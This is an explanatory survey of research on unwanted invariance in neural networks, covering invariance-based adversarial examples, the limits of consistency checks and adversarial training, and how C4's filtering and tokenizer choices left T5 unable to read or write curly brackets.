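A network can give the same answer for every rotated copy of an image while processing the copies differently. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) compares small networks trained on handwritten digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. Some are ordinary networks trained with augmentation. The others share first-layer weights across rotations, which makes them invariant by design, and the researchers call this built-in invariance "genuine".

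Accuracy was almost the same, at 94.0% with augmentation and 94.6% with shared weights. Moskalev and colleagues then computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced an answer, and rotated the maps back to a common orientation. If a network relies on the same strokes of a 4 however the digit is turned, the maps should match. Their similarity was 1.00 for the shared-weight networks and 0.17 for the augmented ones. The augmented networks seemed to have learned separate features for each rotation and mapped them all to the same answer. Their logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, also varied widely between rotated copies of the same digit.

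The invariance learned from augmentation was fragile. As Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing, the augmented networks' predictions soon began to depend on rotation, while those of the shared-weight networks did not. This result is not directly comparable with the carry-over that Kvinge and colleagues found, because they compared a trained network's representations with an untrained network's, whereas Moskalev and colleagues tracked changes in trained networks' output probabilities. Gruver and colleagues also found larger errors on medical images than on ordinary photographs, in both convolutional networks and transformers. An auditor should therefore measure invariance on the kind of data that the model will receive in use.

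Moskalev and colleagues made the features agree by penalizing differences between the logits of rotated copies of an image. Saliency similarity rose to 0.95, but accuracy fell to 87.9%. The networks also became less sensitive to all input changes, not just rotation. The experiments used only small networks and simple images, so large models may behave differently. Saliency maps also depend on the method that produces them.

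If the invariance is a blind spot, separate features might help, because the model may still contain information about rotation that it doesn't use. A linear probe could check this, just as other researchers use probes to look for traces of cameras and image compression.

### The model that never changes its answer

A model that answers "cat" to every input would pass every invariance test. Dividing a unit's variation under a transformation by its variation across inputs exposes a unit that never changes, but it doesn't expose a model that ignores a difference that matters. For example, a traffic-sign classifier that confuses left and right arrows gives very different outputs for arrow signs and stop signs, but almost the same output for an arrow and its mirror image. Its normalised variance under mirroring is close to zero, as it would be for a dog classifier that is right to ignore mirroring.

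The remedy is to pair each invariance test with a test in which the correct answer changes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) included both kinds in CheckList, a method for testing language models. In an "invariance test", the tester makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as adding a typing error. In a "directional expectation test", the change should move the answer in a known way. Neither needs labelled examples, because the tester knows how the change should affect the answer. A third type, the "minimum functionality test", uses simple examples with known answers.

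Ribeiro and colleagues tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on deciding whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. Both models were about 91% accurate on this task, better than people. An invariance test replaced a person's name in both questions, which should not change the answer. BERT wrongly changed its answer in 11.8% of cases and RoBERTa in 9.4%. A second test replaced the name in only one question, which should make the questions different. BERT still called them duplicates in 35.1% of cases and RoBERTa in 30.1%, a larger problem that the invariance test alone would have missed.

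A model that answers "not duplicates" to everything would still pass both tests. Another CheckList test catches such a model by pairing a question with its own paraphrase, so that the correct answer is "duplicates". BERT failed that test in 69.0% of cases and RoBERTa in 25.0%. A constant model, which gives the same answer to every input, also passes some directional tests, such as one that adds "You are lame" to a tweet and requires only that the predicted sentiment not become more positive. To catch a constant model, the tests have to include cases with different correct answers.

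Testers also have to think of the changes to test. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours each to test BERT. Those who received CheckList's list of linguistic abilities and its templates found 6.2 significant bugs on average, compared with 2.2 for those without help.

### Scoring both halves on image captions

Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, applies the same idea to models that score how well a caption fits an image. The benchmark uses 40,000 photographs with five human captions each. A program paraphrases the captions, for example by adding "a photo of" or reordering clauses. It also makes "flips", which replace one word so that the object, colour or number is wrong. If s(I,c) is the score for image I and caption c, there are three metrics:

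- invariance error, the average of |s(I,c) − s(I,c′)| over paraphrases c′
- sensitivity gap, the average of s(I,c) − s(I,c†) over flips c†
- positive rate, the share of flips that score lower than the original caption, which would be about 0.5 for a model that ranks them at random

A good model has a low invariance error, a large sensitivity gap and a positive rate close to 1. Lee tested nine models, including these six:

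| Model | Invariance error | Sensitivity gap | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.866 |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.896 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.908 |
| SigLIP large | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.538 |
| SigLIP base | 0.055 | −0.017 | 0.474 |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.649 |

SigLIP large ranked the correct caption above the flipped one only 54% of the time, compared with 91% for OpenCLIP, although it scored nearly as well as OpenCLIP on invariance.

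Even the better models show weaknesses when the results are separated by type of flip. CLIP ViT-B/16 preferred the original caption in 95.5% of object flips but only 66.5% of number flips. Changing the number lowered its score by 0.004 on average, less than the 0.008 by which a harmless paraphrase moved it.

Lee doesn't divide the invariance error by the typical difference between unrelated captions, so models that spread their scores more widely look less invariant. The positive rate avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Some flipped captions may still be true, for example if a picture contains both a red car and a blue one.

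Lee suggests that SigLIP does badly because its training objective scores each image-caption pair independently, while CLIP's ranks captions against one another. The experiment can't confirm this, because the models also differ in their data and other training choices. SigLIP base is also no better than chance at rejecting the wrong object, which is odd because Lee describes it as strong at classifying images. An auditor should rule out a fault in how the test fed captions to the model before attributing the result to the objective.

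### Which errors a consistency check cannot exclude

Many reliability checks for models that read charts test only for invariance. A program redraws the same data in different styles, the model answers the same question about each chart, and the developer trusts answers that stay the same. Khanbayov and Kurban (August 2026) worked out in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* which errors such a check cannot catch.

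Suppose a model misreads charts systematically, so that it reports e(a) whenever the correct answer is a, whatever the style. An edit to the data changes the correct answer from a to φ(a). Doubling every value in a bar chart, for instance, doubles the height of the tallest bar. The auditor need not know a. They take the model's answer for the original chart, apply φ to it, and compare the result with the model's answer for the edited chart. The error escapes this test exactly when

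e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a)).

In mathematical terms, the error and the edit commute, which means that applying them in either order gives the same result.

Restyling a chart doesn't change the correct answer, so φ(a) = a and both sides equal e(a), whatever e is. A consistency check therefore can't rule out any systematic error, even when added to other tests, though it can catch errors that vary with the style.

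Edits with a known effect on the answer exclude some errors. A model that adds 7 to every value reads a bar of 10 as 17 in every style. When the auditor doubles the data, the model reports 27 instead of 34, which is double its first answer, so the test catches the error. A model that doubles every value passes this test because it reports 20 and then 40. Adding 5 to the original data exposes its error, because it then reports 30 instead of 25, which is 5 more than its first answer.

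These two edits together catch every error of the form e(a) = αa + β. Multiplying the data by c leaves a discrepancy of

e(ca) − c·e(a) = β(1 − c),

and adding δ leaves

e(a + δ) − (e(a) + δ) = δ(α − 1).

If c is not 1 and δ is not 0, both discrepancies are zero only when β = 0 and α = 1, meaning the model reads the chart correctly. A model that reports the same number for every chart has α = 0, so adding δ exposes it. The guarantee assumes exact comparison, but Khanbayov and Kurban allow a 5% tolerance on numerical answers, so small errors can pass.

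Confused labels are harder to catch. If a model always mistakes category A for B and B for A, swapping those two labels in the chart cannot reveal the error, because the confusion commutes with the swap. With m categories, a model could relabel them in m! ways, and 2(m − 2)! of these pass the swap test, including the correct one. If the test instead moves every label one place along in a cycle, only m pass. For six categories, 48 of the 720 relabellings pass the swap test and 6 pass the cycle test. The cycle test passes fewer than the swap test whenever there are at least five categories.

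Khanbayov and Kurban tried both edits on 150 charts with six categories. The swap flagged 8 of them and the cycle flagged 66. They present this eightfold gain as a match for the theory, since 48/6 = 8, but 48 and 6 are the numbers of errors that the swap and the cycle miss. If all 720 relabellings were equally likely, the swap would catch about 93% of them and the cycle about 99%. The experiment supports the advice to use cycles, but the theory didn't predict the size of the gain.

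The REND-EQUIV benchmark pairs restyled charts with edited ones based on the same data. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, answered questions about 900 charts. In 97 cases it gave a wrong answer that stayed largely the same across styles, so a consistency check would have trusted it. Multiplying the data exposed 57 of the 64 such errors it applied to, adding a constant exposed 48 of 64, and swapping labels exposed only 2 of 31. When each method was set to wrongly flag 14% of correct answers, the edits together caught 53.6% of the 97 errors and the model's token probabilities caught 25.8%. The edits caught all 37 of these errors on pie charts but only 1 of 30 on grouped bar charts, where the model may have been confusing labels.

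The 97 cases had been chosen for their stability, which made the comparison partly circular, so Khanbayov and Kurban also classified 200 wrong answers by hand without using the consistency score. The edits caught 92.1% of the numerical errors and 29.8% of the label errors, which fits the theory's account of where the tests are weak. This order can reverse for other faults. In earlier work on classifiers, rearranging the class labels found the most faults, and rescaling was among the least useful edits. An auditor therefore has to choose edits that suit the errors being looked for.

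The theory also assumes that a model misreads the original and edited charts in the same way. This is uncertain when an edit makes a chart easier to read, as adding a constant and deleting the largest value both did in these tests. The method also requires the data behind the chart. To try it on published charts, Khanbayov and Kurban had another model extract the data and then redrew the charts, which worked for 218 of 230. When they doubled the values, GPT-4o's answers failed to double in 47.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 22.0%.

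## Insensitivity recognised as a failure, 2018 to 2020

In 2013, researchers found that a change too small for people to notice could make an image classifier change its answer. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and many later studies tried to keep classifiers' answers steady under small changes. In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues asked instead how much of an image can change without changing a classifier's output. They found that almost everything in it could, which meant that the steadiness earlier work had aimed for could itself be a fault.

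### Inputs that a model cannot tell apart

The pre-image of an input x is the set of all inputs that give the same output as x. Jacobsen and colleagues define three kinds, depending on what counts as the output:

- the layer pre-image contains all inputs that produce the same activations as x at a chosen layer
- the logit pre-image contains all inputs with the same logits (raw scores)
- the argmax pre-image contains all inputs that get the same final answer

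Each set lies inside the next, because identical activations lead to identical logits, and identical logits lead to the same answer.

An invariance-based adversarial example is an input x* that lies in the pre-image of x but has a different correct answer. In symbols,

G(x*) = G(x) and o(x*) ≠ o(x),

where G is the chosen output and o is the oracle, the source of correct answers. In the older, perturbation-based kind of adversarial example, the model's answer changes and the correct answer does not.

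One misclassified image can be an example of both oversensitivity and insensitivity. Suppose a model reads normal 5s and 3s correctly but reads a certain 5 as a 3. Compared with a normal 5, the error shows oversensitivity, because the model's answer changed when the correct answer didn't. Compared with a normal 3, it shows insensitivity, because the model's answer stayed the same when the correct answer changed. This overlap makes some of the later experiments harder to interpret.

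A test for one kind of failure can miss the other. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* with points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Their classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It is nearly 100% accurate because those 10 usually contribute little to the distance. An invariance-based attack can increase only the ignored coordinates of an inner point until it lies on the outer sphere, and the classifier will still label it "inner". A perturbation-based attack can move length from an outer point's visible coordinates into the ignored ones, which changes the label to "inner" even though the point stays on the outer sphere. Perturbation-based attacks on inner points would find no fault, and neither would invariance-based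 attacks on outer points.

### A network that can run backwards

Ordinary networks discard information at many layers, which makes it hard to work out what is in a pre-image. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a network in which every step is reversible and the final state has as many numbers as the input image. A fixed set of 1,000 of these numbers, called z_s, holds the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the classifier ignores the rest, called z_n. For a 224 by 224 colour image, it would ignore 149,528 of the 150,528 numbers.

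The experiment has three steps:

1. Run image A through the network and keep its scores, z_s.
2. Run image B through the network and keep its ignored part, z_n.
3. Join the two parts and run the network backwards to get a new image, x*.

The researchers built x* to get exactly the same 1,000 scores as A, yet it looked like B. If the scores captured what makes A a picture of its class, x* would still have shown A's object, perhaps with B's lighting or background. The researchers could combine almost any image content with any set of scores. They called the new images metamers, and later researchers tested whether people could recognise such images.

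The result doesn't seem to depend on the unusual design. The reversible network had an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet, close to the 30.4% of ResNet18, an ordinary network. Jacobsen and colleagues also found the same failure in ResNet152, a larger ordinary network, when they searched for images that would produce nearly the same scores as a chosen image.

The swap alone is still weak evidence of a blind spot, because joining parts from two images can produce a final state that no natural image would. x* also looks like B but gets A's scores, so it is a perturbation-based adversarial example for B as well.

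Better evidence comes from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on z_n alone, the ignored part of the state. It misread 0.34% of test digits, compared with 0.39% for the classifier that used the scores, so z_n was enough to identify the digit.

### Why training leaves relevant features unused

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the failure largely to cross-entropy training and its lack of incentive to use every relevant feature. The reversible network lets them express this in terms of mutual information:

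I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n|z_s).

The left side is the information the image x contains about the label y. The network can't change this amount, because the network loses no information. The right side divides it into the information in the scores and the information that z_n, the part the classifier ignores, would add. Cross-entropy training increases the first term. Once the scores predict the label well, z_n can add little, even if it contains other features that would predict the label equally well. If every 7 in the training set has a striped background, for example, the scores may depend on the stripes while the shape of the digit ends up in z_n. The classifier then fails when the background changes.

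Their proposed loss adds an opponent N, a classifier that tries to predict the label from z_n. With CE for cross-entropy and F for the main network, training solves

min_F max_N [CE(y, z_s) − CE(y, N(z_n))].

N is trained to reduce its own error, while F is trained to increase that error by removing label information from z_n. If F removes all of it, I(y;z_n) = 0.

Jacobsen and colleagues prove what follows when someone then alters the images. They assume that the alteration adds no label information to z_n, and that knowing z_n doesn't make z_s more informative about the label. Applying the same rule in the other order gives

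I(y;x) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s|z_n) ≤ 0 + I(y;z_s).

The scores can't contain more information about the label than the image does, so the two sides are equal. The scores therefore contain all the information about the label that the altered image does.

On MNIST, swapping z_n after training with this loss changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. The main classifier's error hardly changed, at 0.38%, while the error of a classifier trained on z_n rose from 0.34% to 27.7%. Random guessing would give an error of about 90%, so z_n still contained a lot of label information and the theorem's condition was not met.

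In a harder test, each training image contained an added pixel whose position revealed the digit, but the test images did not. The reversible network misread 57.1% of test digits after ordinary training and 34.7% after training with the new loss. When background textures revealed the digit instead, the new loss reduced the error from 73.7% to 60.0%. Many errors remained, and the loss was designed for reversible networks.

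### Why no radius prevents both failures

The most successful defence against perturbation-based examples was adversarial training. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the most damaging change within a radius ε, and the network learns to give the altered image its original label. Like other forms of augmentation, this assumes that the label is still correct after the change.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when this assumption fails. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives an image a different correct class, and suppose some harmless change is larger than ε*. If ε is below ε*, training doesn't cover the harmless change, and the model may still react to it. If ε is large enough to cover the harmless change, training also covers the change that alters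 the correct class, and the model learns to keep an answer that has become wrong.

In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changed the image by a straight-line distance of 19 between pixel values. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible, so a radius large enough to include that noise also includes the replacement.

This conflict would disappear with a distance measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a measure, a developer would need only one labelled example per class, because a new image would belong to the class of its nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides such a measure, with a distance of 0 between images of the same class and 1 between images of different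 classes. Although a perfect measure is this hard to find, a better approximation could still reduce the conflict.

### The certified digit classifier

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, the only image dataset for which researchers had trained models that withstood large changes. Here the radius limits how much any single pixel can change, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At a radius of 0.4, a black background pixel can turn dark grey and a white stroke can fade to 0.6.

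A simple form of preprocessing shows how a model can withstand such changes and still be wrong. In the 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues consider a classifier that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so this hardly affects accuracy, and most changes smaller than 0.5 don't alter the network's input. But if someone adds grey strokes to a 1 so that people read it as a 4, the preprocessing can delete the strokes, and the network then receives the same image for both digits.

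To create test cases, Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that finds the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moves the original towards that image as far as the radius allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of an image's labellers agreed on a new digit. At a radius of 0.4, 37% of the automated alterations and 88% of the hand-made ones were successful.

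They then tested a classifier that other researchers had published with a proof that, for 87% of MNIST test digits, no change within radius 0.4 could move it from the correct test label. On the automated examples, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with the human labels 60% of the time according to the paper's introduction and 63% according to its results section. On the hand-made examples it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. A classifier that always gave the original label would score about 63% and 12%, because those are the shares of examples on which the alteration failed to change the human label.

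The proof correctly guaranteed that the answer would stay the same, but for many of these digits the right answer had changed. Any specification that requires only constant answers within a radius has the same flaw.

Other defended models had the same problem. At a radius of 0.3, the models that did best against perturbation-based attacks did worst on digits that people had relabelled:

| Model | Correct after a perturbation-based attack | Agrees with people on relabelled digits |
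|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 33% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 8% | 14% |
| Analysis by synthesis, black-and-white version | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 92% | 0% |

The last column covers only about 21 digits, so small differences in it mean little. But in a series of models that Tramèr and colleagues trained, agreement with people fell as the training radius grew. The unwanted invariance also extended beyond the training radius. A model trained at 0.2 agreed with people less often than an undefended model on examples at 0.3 and above, although it had almost no protection against perturbation-based attacks of that size.

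### Why accuracy stays high, and how augmentation can help

All the models in the table were 99% accurate on unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that this is possible because MNIST is unusually tidy, with centred and straightened digits and few intermediate grey values. In tidy data, a feature can predict the label and withstand large changes to the image even though it doesn't determine the correct answer. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which is a fairly good predictor of whether a digit is an 8 in MNIST but presumably a poor one in general.

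They make this precise with an artificial task. The sign of a feature x₁, which equals ½ or −½, determines the correct class. A second feature, x₂, equals 1 or −1. In the real world, x₂ has the same sign as x₁ only slightly more than half the time, but in a tidied dataset the signs might match 99% of the time. A change of up to 0.99 per feature can reverse the sign of x₁ but never that of x₂. A model that uses only x₂ is therefore about 99% accurate under every such change if it is scored against the dataset's original labels. But reversing the sign of x₁ also changes the correct class, so an attacker can make the model wrong on every input by giving x₁ the opposite sign to x₂.

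The task also has many weak features, each slightly correlated with the label in the tidied data. A model that adds them up is too sensitive, because a tiny change to all of them can reverse its prediction. A developer who knows that x₂ and the weak features are irrelevant could remove both faults by randomising those features during training, since only x₁ would still predict the label.

Tramèr and colleagues combined adversarial training on MNIST with small rotations and shifts, which don't change a digit's class. The resulting models agreed with people more often than models given adversarial training alone, but less often than an undefended model.

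### What later work confirmed and revised

The certified result applies to one simple dataset, and many of the constructed inputs are unnatural. A digit with faint grey strokes may never reach a deployed model, so these experiments don't estimate how often such failures occur in use. The trade-off also concerns only the model's final answers. Tramèr and colleagues mention an earlier study in which robust models appeared less invariant in their logits, since it was hard to find images of different classes with nearly the same scores.

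*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the trade-off on MNIST. Adversarial training raised a small network's accuracy on perturbation-based examples from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered its accuracy on hand-made invariance-based examples from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds at once gave 79.0% and 71.0% respectively. The researchers used labels from people for the invariance-based training examples because they found that the automated method did not label them correctly.

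Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) later provided evidence from the small photographs in CIFAR-10, in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. At a radius of 16/255, an altered frog can look partly like a deer, but adversarial training keeps the label "frog". Doubling the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered one method's accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%. The paper's remedy lets the model's prediction shift when a change is likely to affect what people see. It improved robustness at both radii, but it uses the model's own predictions in place of human labels.

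In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found that people can notice changes within a radius of 8/255, which Addepalli and colleagues, like most researchers, had considered imperceptible. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images after attacks within that radius. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the altered images, and on this evidence 727 no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of those 727, the model and most of the people gave the same new label. The benchmark counts these answers as errors, so a model can score higher by ignoring changes that people notice. Three raters from one team is a small sample, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also reports that attacks within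 this radius "not infrequently" changed what people saw.

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) extended the original finding to ordinary ImageNet networks. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the image affects the model's confidence most, and small changes at right angles to it have almost no effect. The paper's algorithm moves an image towards a chosen target in small steps, removes the part of each step that lies along the gradient, and makes a small correction to keep confidence high. In one case, it turned an image of a goose into what people would call a Scottish terrier, while a ResNet-50 still classified it as a goose with high confidence.

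The final image is also a perturbation-based adversarial example for the terrier, so by itself it adds little. The images in between are better evidence of insensitivity. When the researchers blended the original and final images in varying proportions, the model's average confidence in the original class was 0.96. A standard attack can also make the model assign an image to another class, but when they blended such an image with a real image of that class, confidence in that class fell almost to zero partway between the two.

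Adversarial training enlarged the insensitive region for ResNet-50. Across blends of a source image and two of the algorithm's final images, average confidence in the source class rose from 0.56 to 0.83. For DeiT-S, a vision transformer, average confidence fell from 0.68 to 0.59, so the effect may depend on the architecture or the training recipe.

The problem also affects graph neural networks, which classify items in a network of connections. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) attributes a significant part of their measured robustness to predictions that stay the same after the correct answer has changed. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes it as an open question whether training a model against small changes gives any protection against much larger changes that leave its answer the same.

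## Text cleaning rules and tokenizers, from 2019

In the digit experiments, a black-and-white threshold could delete a stroke before the image reached the network. Text goes through similar conversions before it reaches a language model, and some of them turn different strings into the same input. For example, a rule for keeping computer code out of a training set left the model T5 unable to read or write curly brackets.

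### From a web page to a list of numbers

Developers first clean the collected text. Cleaning rules are data filters, so they do not alter what users later type, but the remaining steps are preprocessing and can alter it. A normaliser replaces some characters with others and may also lowercase the text or strip accents. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary, and the model receives only these numbers.

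Some normalisation is useful because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often allows several ways to write the same thing. For example, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a combining accent. The two look identical on screen, so hardly anyone would want a model to distinguish them. A normalisation form called NFC turns both into the single character. Another form, NFKC, also replaces characters that Unicode defines as variants of others, such as superscripts. SentencePiece, the software behind T5's tokenizer, applies a version of NFKC by default.

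| Step | Two different strings | What both become |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | é (one character), é (letter plus accent) | é |
| NFKC | 10², 102 | 102 |
| Lowercasing | US, us | us |
| Accent stripping | papá (Spanish for "dad"), papa ("potato") | papa |
| Replacing unknown symbols | a { b, a ^ b | a [unknown] b |

Only the first row is harmless for every task. NFKC changes 10² into 102, and it turns "1½ tablets" into "11⁄2 tablets", which reads as eleven halves. The model may still infer the intended number from the surrounding words, but it can't recover it from the normalized digits alone.

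Spaces can matter too. Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong to an "if" statement, so replacing every run of spaces and line breaks with one space can make two different programs identical. PaddleNLP's *tokenizer* page documents one version of T5's tokenizer, which has settings for these choices. By default, it keeps capitals and accents but removes extra spaces.

### How T5 lost the curly bracket

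*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced T5 along with its training set, C4, which contains about 750 GB of English text. The text came from the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of the archive consists of menus, error messages and other text that T5's developers thought unlikely to help with their tasks, so they applied these rules:

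- keep only lines that end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark
- drop pages with fewer than five sentences and lines with fewer than three words
- drop pages containing any word on a public list of "bad" words
- drop lines containing the word "Javascript", because many pages carry warnings to switch it on
- drop pages containing the placeholder text "lorem ipsum"
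- drop pages containing a curly bracket, because it is common in programming languages but not in natural text
- keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurs more than once
- keep only pages that a language detector rates as at least 99% likely to be English

T5's developers deliberately chose the rule that removed pages containing a curly bracket, and they published it. The rule worked as a filter for program code, since a page of code is likely to contain a curly bracket. It had an unintended effect when they built a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens from the cleaned text. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) report in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that the mixture was ten parts English to one part each of French, German and Romanian. The software that builds a vocabulary can include only characters that occur in its sample. The sample had no curly brackets in any of the four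 languages, so T5's tokenizer has no token for them.

This tokenizer replaces every unknown symbol with the same placeholder, so the model receives "{x}", "}x{" and "^x^" all as an x between two placeholders. The model also can't write a curly bracket, because it can output only tokens from its vocabulary.

A rule for choosing training pages thus became a permanent part of preprocessing. If the vocabulary had included the bracket, T5's English training pages would still have lacked it, but a developer could have taught the model to use it by fine-tuning on code. Because the vocabulary has no token for the bracket, the tokenizer also replaces it in the fine-tuning data, so ordinary fine-tuning can't help.

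### Writing database queries without brackets

This gap matters to anyone who wants T5 to write in a formal language. In *The Role of Output Vocabulary in T2T LMs for SPARQL Semantic Parsing*, Banerjee, Nair and colleagues (2023) trained T5 to turn questions into SPARQL, a language for querying databases of facts. SPARQL encloses a query's conditions in curly brackets. The researchers knew from earlier work that T5 had trouble with these brackets, so they replaced each one with a short code made of letters.

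With the rest of SPARQL's vocabulary unchanged, the larger of their two models wrote exactly the right query for 74.5% of test questions. The researchers then replaced every SPARQL keyword and symbol with something familiar to T5 and converted the output back. Accuracy rose to 92.5% when the replacements were ordinary English words (SELECT might become DOG, for example) and to 92.6% when they were single characters.

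To find out why the original vocabulary did worse, Banerjee and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen wrong answers. About half of the errors came from other characters that T5 could not handle, such as "^", which they had not thought to replace. If the same share holds for all the larger model's errors, these characters account for about 13 points of the 18-point gap. Query length doesn't explain the gap. Replacing each keyword with a random string of eight letters and digits lengthened the average query from 125 tokens to 263, but accuracy was still 86.7%.

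The researchers had known about the problem but still missed some of the characters. Banerjee and colleagues report that there is no complete list of the tokens that T5 cannot handle or handles poorly. An auditor could list the ones it cannot handle by encoding every Unicode character, decoding the result and noting which characters are not recovered. Finding the tokens that T5 can represent but handles poorly would require testing the model itself.

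### What the word blocklist removed

C4's list of "bad" words, written to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions, had a larger effect on the training data. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without the filter based on this list and found that it reduced the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million (about 8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

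To see what the removed documents were about, the researchers sorted a random sample of 100,000 of them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual.

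The rule also affected dialects of English unequally:

| Most likely dialect of the document | Share removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

After filtering, only 0.07% of C4's documents were in African American English. This estimate comes from a statistical model that infers dialect from word choice. The model was trained on tweets, so it may misjudge longer web pages. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on C4 to do badly on text from and about the affected groups, but they did not test this by training models with and without the blocklist.

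The blocklist had a milder effect on the vocabulary than the bracket rule. The word "sex" has no token of its own, so the tokenizer splits it into "s" and "ex", and the model can still distinguish it from every other word. A tokenizer can build a missing word from shorter pieces if its letters occur elsewhere in the vocabulary, but a missing symbol has no shorter pieces. The model may still have learned little about the word "sex", since C4 contains no English page that uses it.

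### Tokenizers with 32 missing bytes

Many newer tokenizers avoid unknown symbols by working with bytes. UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, represents each character as one to four bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so a vocabulary that includes all 256 can represent any text. A common training method, byte pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbours into a new token.

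Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, trained 44 tokenizers and found that three of them had only 224 of the 256 byte values and no token containing an opening curly bracket. All three had learned their vocabularies from English text alone. The training software had started with only the byte values that occurred in its sample, and merging can't create a missing byte.

Thirteen of the missing byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, so their absence does no harm, but the other 19 can occur in real text. Each tokenizer's sample was 10 GB of web text. That much unfiltered text would very likely contain an opening curly bracket, so an earlier filter like C4's had probably removed the pages with one.

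These tokenizers silently delete bytes they cannot represent, without leaving a placeholder, so "if (a) { b" reaches the model without the "{". Meister had already trained models on mathematics and code with the faulty tokenizers when the gap was discovered, and notes that incomplete alphabets are common. Hugging Face's widely used Tokenizers library can fall back to bytes for unknown characters, but this setting is off by default.

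The models' scores gave no warning. Meister measured how well each model predicted unseen code in bits per byte:

bits per byte = (total loss in bits) / (number of bytes in the original text).

Lower is better. A deleted byte still counts in the denominator, but the model never has to predict it, so it adds nothing to the numerator. Suppose a file has 100 bytes and a model needs 40 bits to predict them all, for a score of 0.40. If the tokenizer deletes characters that would have cost 3 bits and the other predictions don't change, the score improves to 0.37. Among 25 tokenizers, the three with missing bytes took the first three places:

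| English-only tokenizer, by rule for splitting text | Byte values | Bits per byte on code | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-style | 224 | 0.365 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-style | 224 | 0.371 | 2 |
| Punctuation | 224 | 0.372 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-style, retrained | 256 | 0.399 | 23 |

Brackets probably account for little of this difference. The deleted bytes also include the carriage return, an invisible character that ends lines in some files. It appeared in 3.22% of sampled test files but in none of 10,001 sampled code files from the training data. A model with all 256 byte values therefore had to predict a character it had rarely or never encountered, while the faulty tokenizers deleted it. Meister also trained models mainly on natural language, with some code from the same collection as the test files. These models had presumably encountered carriage returns, and their scores with the GPT-4o-style tokenizer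 were 0.5567 for 224 byte values and 0.5568 for all 256.

A test of short Python programs didn't reveal the gap either. Models with two of the faulty tokenizers solved 22.8% and 23.4% of the problems, close to the best result of 25.0%, presumably because such programs seldom need curly brackets.

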